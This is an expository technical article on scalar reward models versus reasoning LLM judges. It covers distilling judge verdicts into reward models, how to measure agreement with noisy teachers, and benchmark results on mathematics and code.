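# Scalar reward models and reasoning judges: where their verdicts differ on mathematics, code and safety

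## Scalar reward models, reasoning judges and distillation

A language model fresh from pretraining can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a good one in post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The response receives a number, called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded responses more likely. Developers can also use the reward outside training, to pick the best of several candidate answers or to separate good examples from bad ones when assembling new training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys these uses.

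For some prompts, a program can compute the reward by running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with a known one. Most prompts can't be checked this way, and human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model to grade responses.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways to turn such a judge's opinion into a reward. In the first, the judge rates every response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the ten scores weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. A judge with probability 0.2 on a 6, 0.5 on a 7 and 0.3 on an 8 returns 7.1. In the second, the judge labels a set of responses beforehand, and a reward model trained on those labels supplies the rewards. The reward model takes much less compute to run than a judge that reasons in writing before each verdict. But it can replace that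 judge only where the two give the same verdicts, and it is far from certain that they do on mathematics, code and safety.

### One score per response

A scalar reward model is a language model with a different output layer. An ordinary language model processes a text in a forward pass: the text goes through the network's layers once, and at the last token (a word or a fragment of one) the result is a long vector, the last hidden state. The usual output layer converts this vector into a score for every token that could come next. A scalar reward model has a linear layer with one output in its place:

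r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h(x, y) is the last hidden state, and w and b are learned weights. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes this construction as the common one. The model takes text as input and outputs a single number, without generating any text.

Hardly anyone can say whether a response deserves 6.2 or 6.8, while saying which of two responses is better is often easy. Training therefore usually works on pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts two scores into a probability that the first response beats the second: σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If y⁺ is the response that the label prefers and y⁻ the other, the loss for the pair is

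−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and training adjusts the weights to make it small.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt that asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. Suppose A is labelled the better response, and a half-trained reward model gives A 1.3 and B 0.5 (invented scores). The difference is 0.8, so the model's probability that A is preferred is σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If B were labelled better, the difference would be −0.8 and the loss 1.17. The gradient is proportional to one minus the model's probability for the labelled winner. That factor is 0.31 when the model ranks this pair correctly and 0.69 when it ranks it wrongly. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely change its weights.

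The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 101.3 and 100.5 would have given the same loss. As Liu and colleagues point out, the objective does not require absolute scores. A model can score every response to one prompt near 40 and every response to another near −3 without penalty. This is harmless when ranking two answers to the same question, but it matters a good deal when someone wants to block every response that scores below a fixed threshold, because training does not give that threshold any meaning.

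### A judge call, step by step

A reasoning judge is a language model that keeps its ordinary output layer and writes a rationale before it decides. Lee and colleagues prompt the judge in two steps. The first prompt contains instructions describing the task, optional worked examples, the user's text and the two candidate responses, and it ends by asking which response is better and why. After the judge writes its rationale, a second prompt combines the first prompt, the rationale and a closing cue such as "Preferred Response=". The experimenters then read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to sum to one, which gives the verdict and its confidence.

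On the ocean pair, the judge that Mahan and colleagues trained wrote that A was thin but named two species, and that B was more detailed but named three when the user had asked for two. It then chose A. The number of species is the kind of detail that decides a pair like this one. The underlying model, without that training, wrote that B's longer list could be more helpful to the user.

Each token of the rationale requires another forward pass and then becomes input to all later passes. A 150-token rationale therefore puts about 150 passes between the question and the verdict, whereas a scalar model has none. Many current judges write the rationale in a hidden "thinking" phase and return only a verdict. They are still reasoning judges, because the verdict depends on text the model wrote first.

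### From judge to reward model

Distillation here means training a reward model (the student) to reproduce the verdicts of a judge (the teacher). A developer first samples two responses to each prompt in a set, typically from the policy that the reward model will later score. Lee and colleagues instead used pairs from existing collections, including summaries of Reddit posts and conversations with an assistant, and replaced the human preference labels with a judge's.

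The teacher then labels every pair twice, once with A first and once with B first, because judges' verdicts shift with the order of presentation. Lee and colleagues found this position bias especially common in smaller models. Suppose the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so that the two verdicts contradict each other. Discarding such pairs keeps the labels clean, but most of them are close calls, so the student is trained on few of them. Lee and colleagues kept these pairs and averaged the two runs, which here gives a soft label of 0.6 for A.

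Training on a soft label q uses the same machinery with both outcomes weighted:

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

This loss is smallest when σ(d) equals q. For q = 0.6, the best difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so if the student scores A higher by 0.8, training shrinks that gap. If the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.8 in the other, q is the average, 0.85, and the best difference is about 1.73. The student's margins therefore come to reflect how confident the teacher was. Hard labels lose this information because they record only the winner, so teacher probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "A".

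In either case, the student isn't trained on the teacher's written reasoning. If the teacher finds a sign error in the fourth line of one proof, the student's training example contains only the two proofs and the verdict "B". The student could learn to predict that verdict from the sign error or from some other property of the text, such as length.

The student's input is usually just a prompt and a single response, so it also lacks the teacher's instructions and the competing response that the teacher compared. Scoring each response separately also forces a consistent order on the responses, so no scalar model can match all three verdicts of a teacher that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

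The last step is to test the student on pairs held back from training. The test can measure agreement, the share of pairs on which the student gives the teacher's verdict, right or wrong, and accuracy, the share on which it matches an independently established label. Lee and colleagues' "AI labeler alignment" is the teacher's accuracy against human preferences, so it doesn't show how faithfully the student copied the teacher. Their student was also a much smaller model than their teacher (the "Extra-Small" and "Large" versions of Google's PaLM 2), as is common. This makes disagreements between them hard to explain, because they could come from the student's lack of reasoning, its smaller size, or both.

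Few studies report how often a student agrees with its own teacher in each category. Most of the evidence on mathematics, code and safety comes from the accuracy of scalar models and judges that different groups trained separately. It can show that one kind of model does worse in some category, but it is only indirect evidence of what a particular distillation run will lose.

### Judges that decide at once

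A judge with a language model's ordinary output layer doesn't have to write out its reasoning. A verdict-only judge is a language model that must answer immediately. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), the prompt for this requires exactly one token, Yes or No, and the score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). If Yes has probability 0.54 and No has 0.18, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.75.

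Such a judge makes a useful control because the same model can be tested with and without written reasoning. Mahan and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which had not been trained as a judge, on RewardBench, a test set described below. It was right on 60.6% of the pairs when it answered immediately and 75.2% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The second figure comes from a majority vote over 32 sampled rationales, so some of the gain may be due to the voting.

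In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, a further kind of one-pass judge, usually called a decision model. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) presented it as a model for decisions inside software. A program sends Jev a text and a typed question, which can be yes/no, a choice among named options or a rating on an ordered scale. Jev returns a probability for each possible answer and generates no text. The label "System One" comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive judgment (Kumari, 2026, *What is Jev?*). Almeida's claim that Jev matches existing language models on such tasks comes from the vendor, but others have since tested it. Many models with the same interface followed within weeks.

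Jev's inner workings are not public, but open versions show that the idea is simple to implement. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) take an ordinary language model's scores for the first token of an answer and keep only those for the permitted options. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) uses a similar method, with a letter for each option and a small trainable correction. To compare two responses, one gives the model the prompt and both responses and asks "A or B?".

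Unlike a scalar reward model, then, a decision model sees both responses at once, along with a question that says what to look for. Most decision models also learned from broad collections of questions, with no particular judge to imitate, though some did learn from reasoning. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with up to 27 billion parameters and a linear layer on the last hidden state, much like a reward model's but with one output per option. Its main reasoning teacher answers each training question twice, directly and after thinking. If the direct answer has a confidence of at least 0.8, that answer is the target. Otherwise the target is the average of the two, so a direct 0.55 and a post-thinking 0.95 become 0.75. The loss also gives a weight of 0.3 to the known correct answer, so the student does not learn only from the teacher, and the teacher was answering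 general questions rather than acting specifically as a judge of responses. Duan and colleagues trained a model on its own conclusions after reasoning, without any correct answers. On their benchmark of general decisions, their 27-billion-parameter student scored 79.2%, against 79.5% for the original model with reasoning and 73.8% without.

None of these models is a scalar head distilled from a judge, so results on them do not transfer directly. The results are still useful because these models, like scalar reward models, decide without writing anything, and because researchers have compared them with reasoning judges on identical items. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with fourteen generative models and two reward models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested fourteen decision models against two verdict-only and two reasoning judges. If even one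 decision model equals a reasoning judge in some category, a single pass can be enough there, and a scalar model that fails in that category probably fails for another reason, such as its training data or the lack of a second response to compare. A decision model's failure is much weaker evidence that a single pass is not enough. Subramanian's fourteen models ranged from 66.6% to 84.6% on the same 350 pairs, so a poor result from one of them may reflect only that model.

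### Five test sets

Nearly all accuracy figures in this field come from a few public test sets. The sizes below are for the full sets, except that JudgeBench's is for its most used part, which has responses by GPT-4o.

| Test set | Size | What one item asks | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Which response is better, in chat, difficult chat, safety or reasoning | 50% |
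| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Which of four responses is the right one (scored differently in one domain) | 25% |
| RM-Bench | 11,943 pairs | Which response is correct, with the style of both varied | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Which response is correct, in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code | 50% |
| LLMBar | 419 pairs | Which response follows the instruction | 50% |

In RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, a reward model scores the two responses to a prompt separately and gets the item right if the better one scores higher. The reasoning category has 984 pairs of correct and buggy code in six programming languages and 447 pairs in mathematics. Each mathematics item pairs a human's reference solution with a model's wrong one, so a judge could gain points by recognising which solution the human wrote. In the safety category, the better response is sometimes a refusal and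 sometimes an answer to a harmless question that contains an alarming word.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. Its six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the topic of the request) and ties. Questions in the ties domain have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring some right answers over others. Some of the labels rely on language models. In factuality, a response was labelled accurate or inaccurate when two model judges independently agreed, so a model's score in that domain partly measures its agreement with those judges.

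To test whether style sways a judge, RM-Bench varies how answers are written while keeping their content fixed. The informative pairs are those in which the wrong answer is more elaborate. JudgeBench emphasizes objective correctness, and Li and colleagues use it for verdicts that require a judge to reason.

LLMBar has 100 ordinary response pairs and 319 adversarial ones designed to fool language models acting as judges. In many of the adversarial pairs, the worse response is a good answer to a slightly different request. All 419 pairs are also in RewardBench, where they make up most of the difficult-chat category, so a model's scores on the two benchmarks are not fully independent.

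## How to measure where the two disagree

Most published comparisons give one accuracy figure for a scalar model and another for a judge. A developer who wants to replace the judge with the scalar model needs to know how often the two agree, which the accuracy figures only loosely constrain.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose that on yes/no verdicts a teacher is right 93% of the time and its student 80% (invented figures). How often they agree depends on whether they make their mistakes on the same items. Out of 1,000 items:

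| Where the errors fall | Both right | Only teacher right | Only student right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student repeats every teacher error | 800 | 130 | 0 | 70 | 87% |
| Errors are independent | 744 | 186 | 56 | 14 | 75.8% |
| They never err on the same item | 730 | 200 | 70 | 0 | 73% |

If two judges have accuracies t and s, their agreement on binary verdicts lies between |t + s − 1| and 1 − |t − s|. Two judges that are both 80% accurate may agree on everything or on only 60% of items, so equal benchmark scores are poor evidence that one can replace the other. Judges whose accuracies differ by 13 points must disagree on at least 13% of items.

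Raw agreement also overstates how well the student matches the teacher when one verdict dominates. If the teacher passes 95% of responses, a student that passes everything agrees with it 95% of the time but catches none of the responses the teacher fails. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by computing (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often two unrelated judges with the same verdict rates would agree. The student that passes everything has a kappa of zero. When one kind of error is much more harmful than the other, as in safety work, an evaluator should report false alarms and misses separately, because kappa combines them into one number.

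### Noise in the teacher's verdicts

A reasoning judge usually samples its rationale, so two runs on the same item can end in different verdicts. Suppose it gives one verdict 90% of the time and the other 10%. A student model trained on the judge's verdicts that always gives the same answer can match a fresh run at most 90% of the time, by picking the more common verdict. Two runs of the judge match only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The student can therefore match the judge more often than the judge's own runs match each other, because the student's answer doesn't vary.

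The ceiling on agreement with the teacher is the share of runs that give the teacher's most common verdict on an item, averaged over all items. Running the teacher twice on each item isn't enough to find it, because some items are noisier than others. A repeat rate of 82% could come from a teacher that splits 90/10 on every item, which gives a ceiling of 90%, or from one that always gives the same verdict on 64% of items and splits 50/50 on the rest, which gives a ceiling of 82%. More runs help, but measuring the majority's share on the same runs that determined the majority gives too high an estimate. With four runs on a 50/50 item, that share averages 69% instead of 50%. A simple remedy is to take the majority verdict of three runs, check whether the fourth matches it, and repeat with each run held out in turn.

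Order effects further lower the ceiling on agreement for scalar models, whose verdicts can't depend on which response comes first. Where the teacher's verdict flips with the order, the student can match it in one order at most. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) distilled GPT-4's judgments into smaller models and found that GPT-4 itself gave the same result in both orders on 85.8% of pairs. A scalar student could therefore have matched at most 85.8 + 14.2/2 = 92.9% of GPT-4's verdicts, with each order counted separately. Averaging the teacher's verdicts over both orders before the comparison removes this extra limit.

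A teacher may be much noisier in one category than in another, which affects where it and the student disagree. Suppose the teacher's ceiling on agreement is 85% in mathematics and 97% in chat, and the student agrees with it on 80% and 88% of items. Agreement is lower in mathematics, but distillation has lost more in chat, where the student falls 9 points short of the ceiling, compared with 5 points in mathematics.

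### Two distillation results

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) distilled GPT-5 into How2Judge, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen 3. How2Judge checks step-by-step instructions for any failure serious enough to defeat their purpose, such as a recipe without cooking times or a property sale that skips a compulsory waiting period. Teacher and student both judge against a reference procedure that they may treat as correct. For the training data, they ran GPT-5 twice on each example and kept only the examples where the two verdicts matched. They then tested the student on 200 items that three people had annotated.

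How2Judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of these items and with the human majority on 80.5%. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 83.0%. If both GPT-5 figures come from the same run, these percentages imply that both judges were right on 154 items and both were wrong on 27, while GPT-5 alone was right on 12 and How2Judge alone on 7. The two judges therefore disagreed on 19 items, although their accuracy differed by only 2.5 points, or five items.

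The two models also share most of their errors. How2Judge was wrong on 27 of the 34 items that GPT-5 got wrong, perhaps because it learned GPT-5's mistakes. Some of those 27 items may also have doubtful labels, since a single annotator matched the other annotators only 85% to 88% of the time. The models would have agreed on about 70% of items if their errors were independent. The verdicts were split almost evenly between pass and fail, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is 0.81, which is high.

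The implications of the 90.5% for one-pass judges are less clear. How2Judge generates text and has no scalar head. The prompt for GPT-5 requires a written explanation and a list of failures, and the verdict depends on whether the list is empty. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned How2Judge on GPT-5's annotations, but they don't say in their account of the fine-tuning whether it writes the explanation too. Their result is good evidence that a small judge can follow a much larger one on a narrow task when it has a reference answer, but I wouldn't count it as evidence about judging without reasoning.

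JudgeLM is easier to interpret on this point because its students write two scores first and explain them only if asked, so they can be used as verdict-only judges. Zhu and colleagues trained them on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments. Without a reference answer, the 7-billion-parameter student agreed with GPT-4 81.1% of the time, the 13-billion student 84.3% and the 33-billion student 89.0%. JudgeLM also reports the largest student's agreement by subject, which seems to be rare. The approximate 95% intervals below are based on the number of items in each subject.

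| Subject | Items | Agreement with GPT-4 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 373 | 88.4% | 85–91% |
| Coding | 201 | 88.1% | 83–92% |
| Role play | 77 | 88.0% | 79–94% |
| Writing | 625 | 87.3% | 84–90% |
| Mathematics | 250 | 86.5% | 82–90% |

Mathematics ranks last, but the gap is small enough that chance could explain it. A ten-point loss in mathematics or code would probably have been visible here, and there is no sign of one.

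That is reassuring only if the teacher, GPT-4, reasoned before it scored, and it may not have. The training examples put the scores before the reasons, so GPT-4's verdicts may not have depended on its written explanations. The answers also came from open models of 2023, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than those of current models. GPT-4 produced the validation labels, but Zhu and colleagues checked and re-annotated them to fit human preference, so "agreement" here partly measures accuracy.

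On a separate set with human labels, the 33-billion-parameter student agreed with the humans on 75.2% of items, while its teacher, GPT-4, agreed with them on 66.5%. The student and GPT-4 therefore disagreed with each other on at least 8.7% of the items.

Neither study uses a scalar model as the student, so a developer who needs to know how often a scalar model agrees with its own reasoning teacher in each category will probably have to measure it.

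### Running the measurement

The first step is to fix the teacher's model version, prompt, sampling settings and any reference answer, because changing any of these can change the verdicts. GPT-4 gave different scores and judgments on most of Zhu and colleagues' samples when they added a reference answer.

Next, the developer sets aside test prompts in each category before training the student. The split should be by prompt, because a student trained on one pair of answers to a question has an advantage on another pair from the same question. The test responses should come from the policy that the student will score. The test should include the teacher's close calls even if the developer dropped them from training, as Chang and colleagues did, because leaving them out of the test overstates agreement in use.

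A test with about 200 items per category has a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 90% to 80%. Distinguishing 88.4% from 86.5%, the spread across JudgeLM's subjects, would take roughly 4,500 items per category. Public test sets are often too small for such fine distinctions. RewardBench 2 has 183 mathematics prompts, so a measured accuracy of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 63% to 76%.

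The teacher then judges every test pair several times, perhaps four, in each order. The student scores each response once, and its verdict is the response with the higher score. If the task is pass/fail, the developer must also choose a score threshold, using items that are not in the test set.

For each category, the results should include the teacher's ceiling, the student's agreement with the teacher, and the accuracy of both against labels that don't come from the teacher. It also helps to report separately how many items only the teacher judges correctly and how many only the student does.

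Confidence intervals need to account for items that share a prompt. The model card for *JSL-9B-judge*, a 9-billion-parameter medical judge distilled from a 27-billion-parameter model, describes a test with 12,290 pass/fail decisions on 1,547 examples. That is about eight decisions per example, and decisions about the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them were 0.3 (an invented value), the 12,290 decisions would carry about as much information as 4,000 independent ones. The usual solution is to resample whole prompts, which means drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the decisions for each, recomputing agreement, and repeating this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

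### Comparing models that were trained separately

A scalar reward model and a reasoning judge from different groups usually differ in other ways besides reasoning, and any of these can make their verdicts differ in a way that looks like the effect of reasoning.

Differences in model size and training labels can easily be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. With 3,500 training examples, JudgeLM's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 75.9% at 7 billion parameters to 85.4% at 33 billion. Increasing the number of examples to 100,000 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's agreement to 83.7%. Training the small model to explain before scoring made almost no difference (75.5%, compared with 75.9%). A comparison between a large reasoning judge and a small scalar model could therefore have attributed to reasoning a gain of nearly ten points that came from size.

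The content of the labels matters as well as their number. A scalar model trained on the preferences of people who liked polished answers will favour a polished wrong one. A judge trained on verified answers may not, but its advantage would then come from the labels. Models with the same starting point can also perform differently. Malik and colleagues list two scalar models with 8 billion parameters, both built on Llama 3.1, that score 66.3% and 44.4% on precise instruction following. They also found that reward models built on different post-trained versions of the same base model differ in ability.

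The training objective can itself create a gap between the two. Bradley–Terry training gives no meaning to a fixed score threshold, so a scalar model may do badly on a pass/fail test even if it orders every pair correctly. A judge trained to answer "pass" or "fail" is tested on the task it was trained for.

It also matters whether a judge sees one response or both. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, ran the same judges with and without a brief written explanation. On RewardBench's reasoning category, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave these accuracies:

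| What the judge does | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rates each response separately | 81.9% | 70.2% |
| Sees both and picks one | 64.6% | 78.3% |

The same model on the same items loses 12 points from writing an explanation when it scores each response separately, and gains 14 when it compares two responses side by side. Wang and colleagues think the loss arises because a judge that has written an explanation concentrates its probability on one score, which hides small differences between responses. This complicates comparisons with scalar models, because a scalar model sees one response at a time and most reasoning judges see two.

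Whether an explanation improves a judge's accuracy can depend on how the score is calculated. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate single responses from 1 to 9. An explanation raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 85.1% when they used its most likely score, but lowered it from 88.0% to 87.4% when they used the probability-weighted mean.

Ties explain much of the difference between using a judge's most likely score and using the weighted mean of its scores. When the judges scored without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses on 17% of pairs, and Llama's on 35%. Each tie earned half a point. The weighted mean broke those ties correctly about 70% of the time. Scalar models avoid this penalty because they almost never tie. But if a teacher can answer "tie" and the student can't, every tie counts as a disagreement, however well the student has learned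 to rank.

The method of combining verdicts from the two answer orders has a similar effect. When a judge picks a different winner after the answers are swapped, an evaluator who takes one verdict per order records a tie, while one who averages the probabilities first usually gets a winner. For Llama on RewardBench, with "tie" as a permitted answer, taking one verdict per order gave 56.7% accuracy and averaging the probabilities gave 73.1%. If an evaluator averaged probabilities for a reasoning judge but took one verdict per order for a verdict-only judge, the 16-point difference would look like a benefit of reasoning.

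Published leaderboards can also favor generative judges. Malik and colleagues tested each generative judge with two prompts, one to pick the best of four responses and one to rate each response alone, and reported the better result. A scalar model has no prompt to choose, so it has only one result to report.

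## Testing mathematics and code

A scalar reward model's accuracy on mathematics and code depends heavily on the test. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, is right on 96.2% of RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists entirely of mathematics and code. *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model is right on 60.6% of the mathematics pairs and 54.5% of the code pairs in RM-Bench.

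Guessing scores 50% on both tests, so the raw accuracies understate the contrast. If a model identifies the right answer on a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 96.2% then corresponds to identifying the right answer on 92% of pairs, 60.6% to 21%, and 54.5% to 9%.

All figures in this section are accuracies. None of the scalar models learned from the judges it is compared with, so the accuracy gaps between them are only indirect evidence about distillation.

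### How the pairs are built

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, humans wrote all the correct solutions and models wrote all the incorrect ones, so Skywork's model may have scored well there by telling human solutions from model-written ones.

The code pairs do not have this flaw, since each contains two versions of a program, one with a bug, but they are easy for another reason. Li and colleagues describe the bugs as visible in the text, and a wrong operator in a short, familiar function can look out of place, like a misspelled word. Noticing it takes skill but little calculation. In Li and colleagues' tests, both Jev 1.13 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning judge, got 99–100% of these pairs right, which leaves almost no room for reasoning to help.

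RM-Bench keeps style from helping a model pick the right answer. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer that differ in a subtle point of content, and each answer is written in three increasingly elaborate styles. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt, or 11,943 pairs from 1,327 prompts. The right answer is more elaborate in three of the nine pairs, plainer in three, and matched in style in three. A model that always picks the more elaborate answer, and guesses when the styles match, therefore scores 50% on average.

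Skywork's model often prefers the more elaborate answer even when it is wrong. Across all four RM-Bench domains (chat, mathematics, code and safety), it scores 89.0% when the right answer is more elaborate, 74.7% when the styles match and 46.6% when the wrong answer is more elaborate. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar model nearly nine times as large, scores 91.8%, 76.1% and 44.8%, so both do worse than chance when the wrong answer is more elaborate.

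Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because the safety pairs get the same treatment and Skywork's model scores 95.7% on them. The model can evidently rank answers correctly despite their style when it detects what makes an answer right. In mathematics and code it often doesn't detect this, and style then has more influence on its scores.

### One bug, two programs

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the largest sum of k consecutive numbers in a list `a`. Two responses are identical except for one line:

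- Program A: `for i in range(len(a) - k + 1):`
- Program B: `for i in range(len(a) - k):`

In both programs, `i` is the position where a run of k numbers starts, and `range(m)` counts from 0 to m − 1. For the list [2, 1, 5, 1, 9] and k = 2, the sums are 3, 6, 6 and 10. Program A tries all four starting positions and returns 10. Program B stops one position early and returns 6.

A reasoning judge can write out that the list has five numbers, so the last run of two starts at position 3, and that B's loop ends at position 2, so B misses that run. Each step depends on the one before, which the judge can reread. But B fails only when the last run has a larger sum than all the others. On the list [9, 1, 5, 1, 2], both programs return 10, so a judge that traces only that list may wrongly conclude that both are correct.

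A scalar model receives one program at a time and must give B the lower score without seeing A. It could in principle compute the loop's end point inside its layers. It would be easier to give a higher score to programs containing `len(a) - k + 1`, which is common in correct programs of this type. A model trained on a lot of code may do only that, and here it gives the right ranking.

If the task changes to finding the largest value of `a[i + k] - a[i]`, the last valid `i` is one lower than before, so B's loop is correct and A's reads past the end of the list. The correct verdict reverses even though neither loop line has changed, and a model that relies on the familiar expression gets it wrong.

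Program B might also come with cues unrelated to the loop, such as a comment on every line, a paragraph about running time and an assurance that the code handles all edge cases. In ordinary preference data, these features probably accompany better answers more often than not, so training pushes a scalar model to give higher scores to answers that have them.

A judge can solve a mathematics problem itself and see which response ends with the same number, so it doesn't need to find a wrong sign partway through a solution. This usually doesn't work for code, because two correct programs can look quite different. A judge that writes its own program still has to work out what each response does.

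### Reasoning reward models

The comparison between scalar reward models and reasoning judges goes back to *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), which treated reward modelling as next-token prediction so that a model could write out its reasoning before scoring a solution. In 2025, several groups trained judges specifically to reason at length.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built reasoning judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each judge first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a list of weighted criteria and applies them to both responses. For mathematics and code, it solves the problem, then evaluates both responses against its own solution. One set of judges starts from Qwen 2.5 Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, and is first trained on 8,700 example judgments written by stronger models such as o3 and Claude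 3.7 Sonnet. The other set starts from a Qwen model already trained on 800,000 reasoning examples produced with DeepSeek's models. Both sets are then trained with reinforcement learning.

ReasonGRM has 32 billion parameters and starts from QwQ, an open model made for long reasoning. Chen, Gao and colleagues give its accuracy on RM-Bench next to that of scalar models and other judges:

| Model | Kind | Mathematics | Code |
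|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | Scalar | 71.4% | 49.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 60.6% | 54.5% |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | Scalar | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 65.6% | 56.8% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Scalar | 59.8% | 59.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model as judge | 62.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | General model as judge | 67.5% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General model as judge | 73.9% | 63.7% |
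| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen Instruct | Trained to reason | 80.2% | 66.8% |
| RM-R1 32B, from the DeepSeek-trained model | Trained to reason | 91.8% | 74.1% |
| ReasonGRM 32B | Trained to reason | 94.7% | 80.3% |

The best reasoning judge beats the best scalar model by 23 points in mathematics and 21 in code. The *RM-R1* paper gives the same overall scores for the baselines both papers include. Some of its baseline scores come from earlier reports, so I wouldn't count the two papers as independent measurements.

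The general models in the middle of the table are hardly better than the scalar ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model by 2 points in mathematics and ties with it in code. GPT-4o leads Skywork's model by 7 points in mathematics and 9 in code. These judges can write an explanation before the verdict, but that evidently isn't enough to make them much better. The two large RM-R1 judges are the same size and both write out a solution first, yet they differ by 12 points in mathematics and 7 in code. The better one starts from a model with far more training in solving problems, which is probably what a judge needs when it works by solving the problem and comparing the answers with its own solution.

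Among the scalar models, size makes little difference to scores. The smallest has the best score in mathematics but performs at chance in code, and the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model does worse than the 8-billion-parameter one in both. A general limit on what a model can do in one pass would not easily explain this uneven pattern. Differences in training data seem more likely.

ReasonGRM's lead over the Skywork models is unlikely to come from better preference labels, because it was trained on about 80,000 preference pairs that Skywork released. It could come from the larger and more capable starting model. For RM-R1, Chen, Li and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the effect of reasoning from such causes. They fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data to give a verdict without reasoning. Over all of RM-Bench, this verdict-only judge scored 75.4%,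 compared with 79.1% for RM-R1 and 70.9% for the best scalar baseline. So 4.5 points of RM-R1's 8.2-point lead over the scalar model remain without any written reasoning. Those 4.5 points could come from the base model, from the extra mathematics and code pairs in the training data, or from seeing both responses at once. The figures also cover chat and safety, so the part due to reasoning may be larger in mathematics and code alone.

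### Small reasoning judges can be worse

Reasoning judges lose most of their advantage at small sizes. The two RM-R1 judges with 7 billion parameters score 80.1% and 85.2% on RewardBench, 7 to 12 points below the 92.5% of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model. On RM-Bench they score 72.4% and 70.2%, only slightly above the scalar model's 70.1%.

*ReasonGRM* contains a closer comparison, although the experiment had another purpose. In it, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was fine-tuned on rationales from a larger judge. Skywork's scalar model is built on Llama 3.1 at the same size. In RewardBench's reasoning category, the fine-tuned reasoning judge scored 74.0%, 22 points below the scalar model's 96.2%. After the same fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 scored 84.4% with 7 billion parameters and 93.8% with 14 billion.

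A judge that can't solve the problem probably gains little from trying, and its reasoning may lead it to the wrong verdict. But this is also the category where a model might score well by recognising who wrote a solution. Chen, Gao and colleagues don't report RM-Bench scores for the small judges, so it isn't clear how much of the 22-point lead would remain on pairs where authorship gives no clue.

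### Rewarding only the verdict

During reinforcement learning, RM-R1 gives a judge +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. ReasonGRM also bases its reward only on the verdict. Neither reward depends on whether the rationale identifies the error. A judge that misses the error can still guess the better of two responses half the time, and when it guesses right, training reinforces whatever rationale it wrote.

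ReasonGRM's filter probably does little to limit this, because it keeps nearly all the pairs on which the judge is guessing. The judge produces several verdicts on each pair, and training skips the pair if all of them are right (too easy) or all of them are wrong (too hard). A judge that is guessing rarely gives the same verdict every time. With eight verdicts (a number chosen for illustration), it would do so less than 1% of the time.

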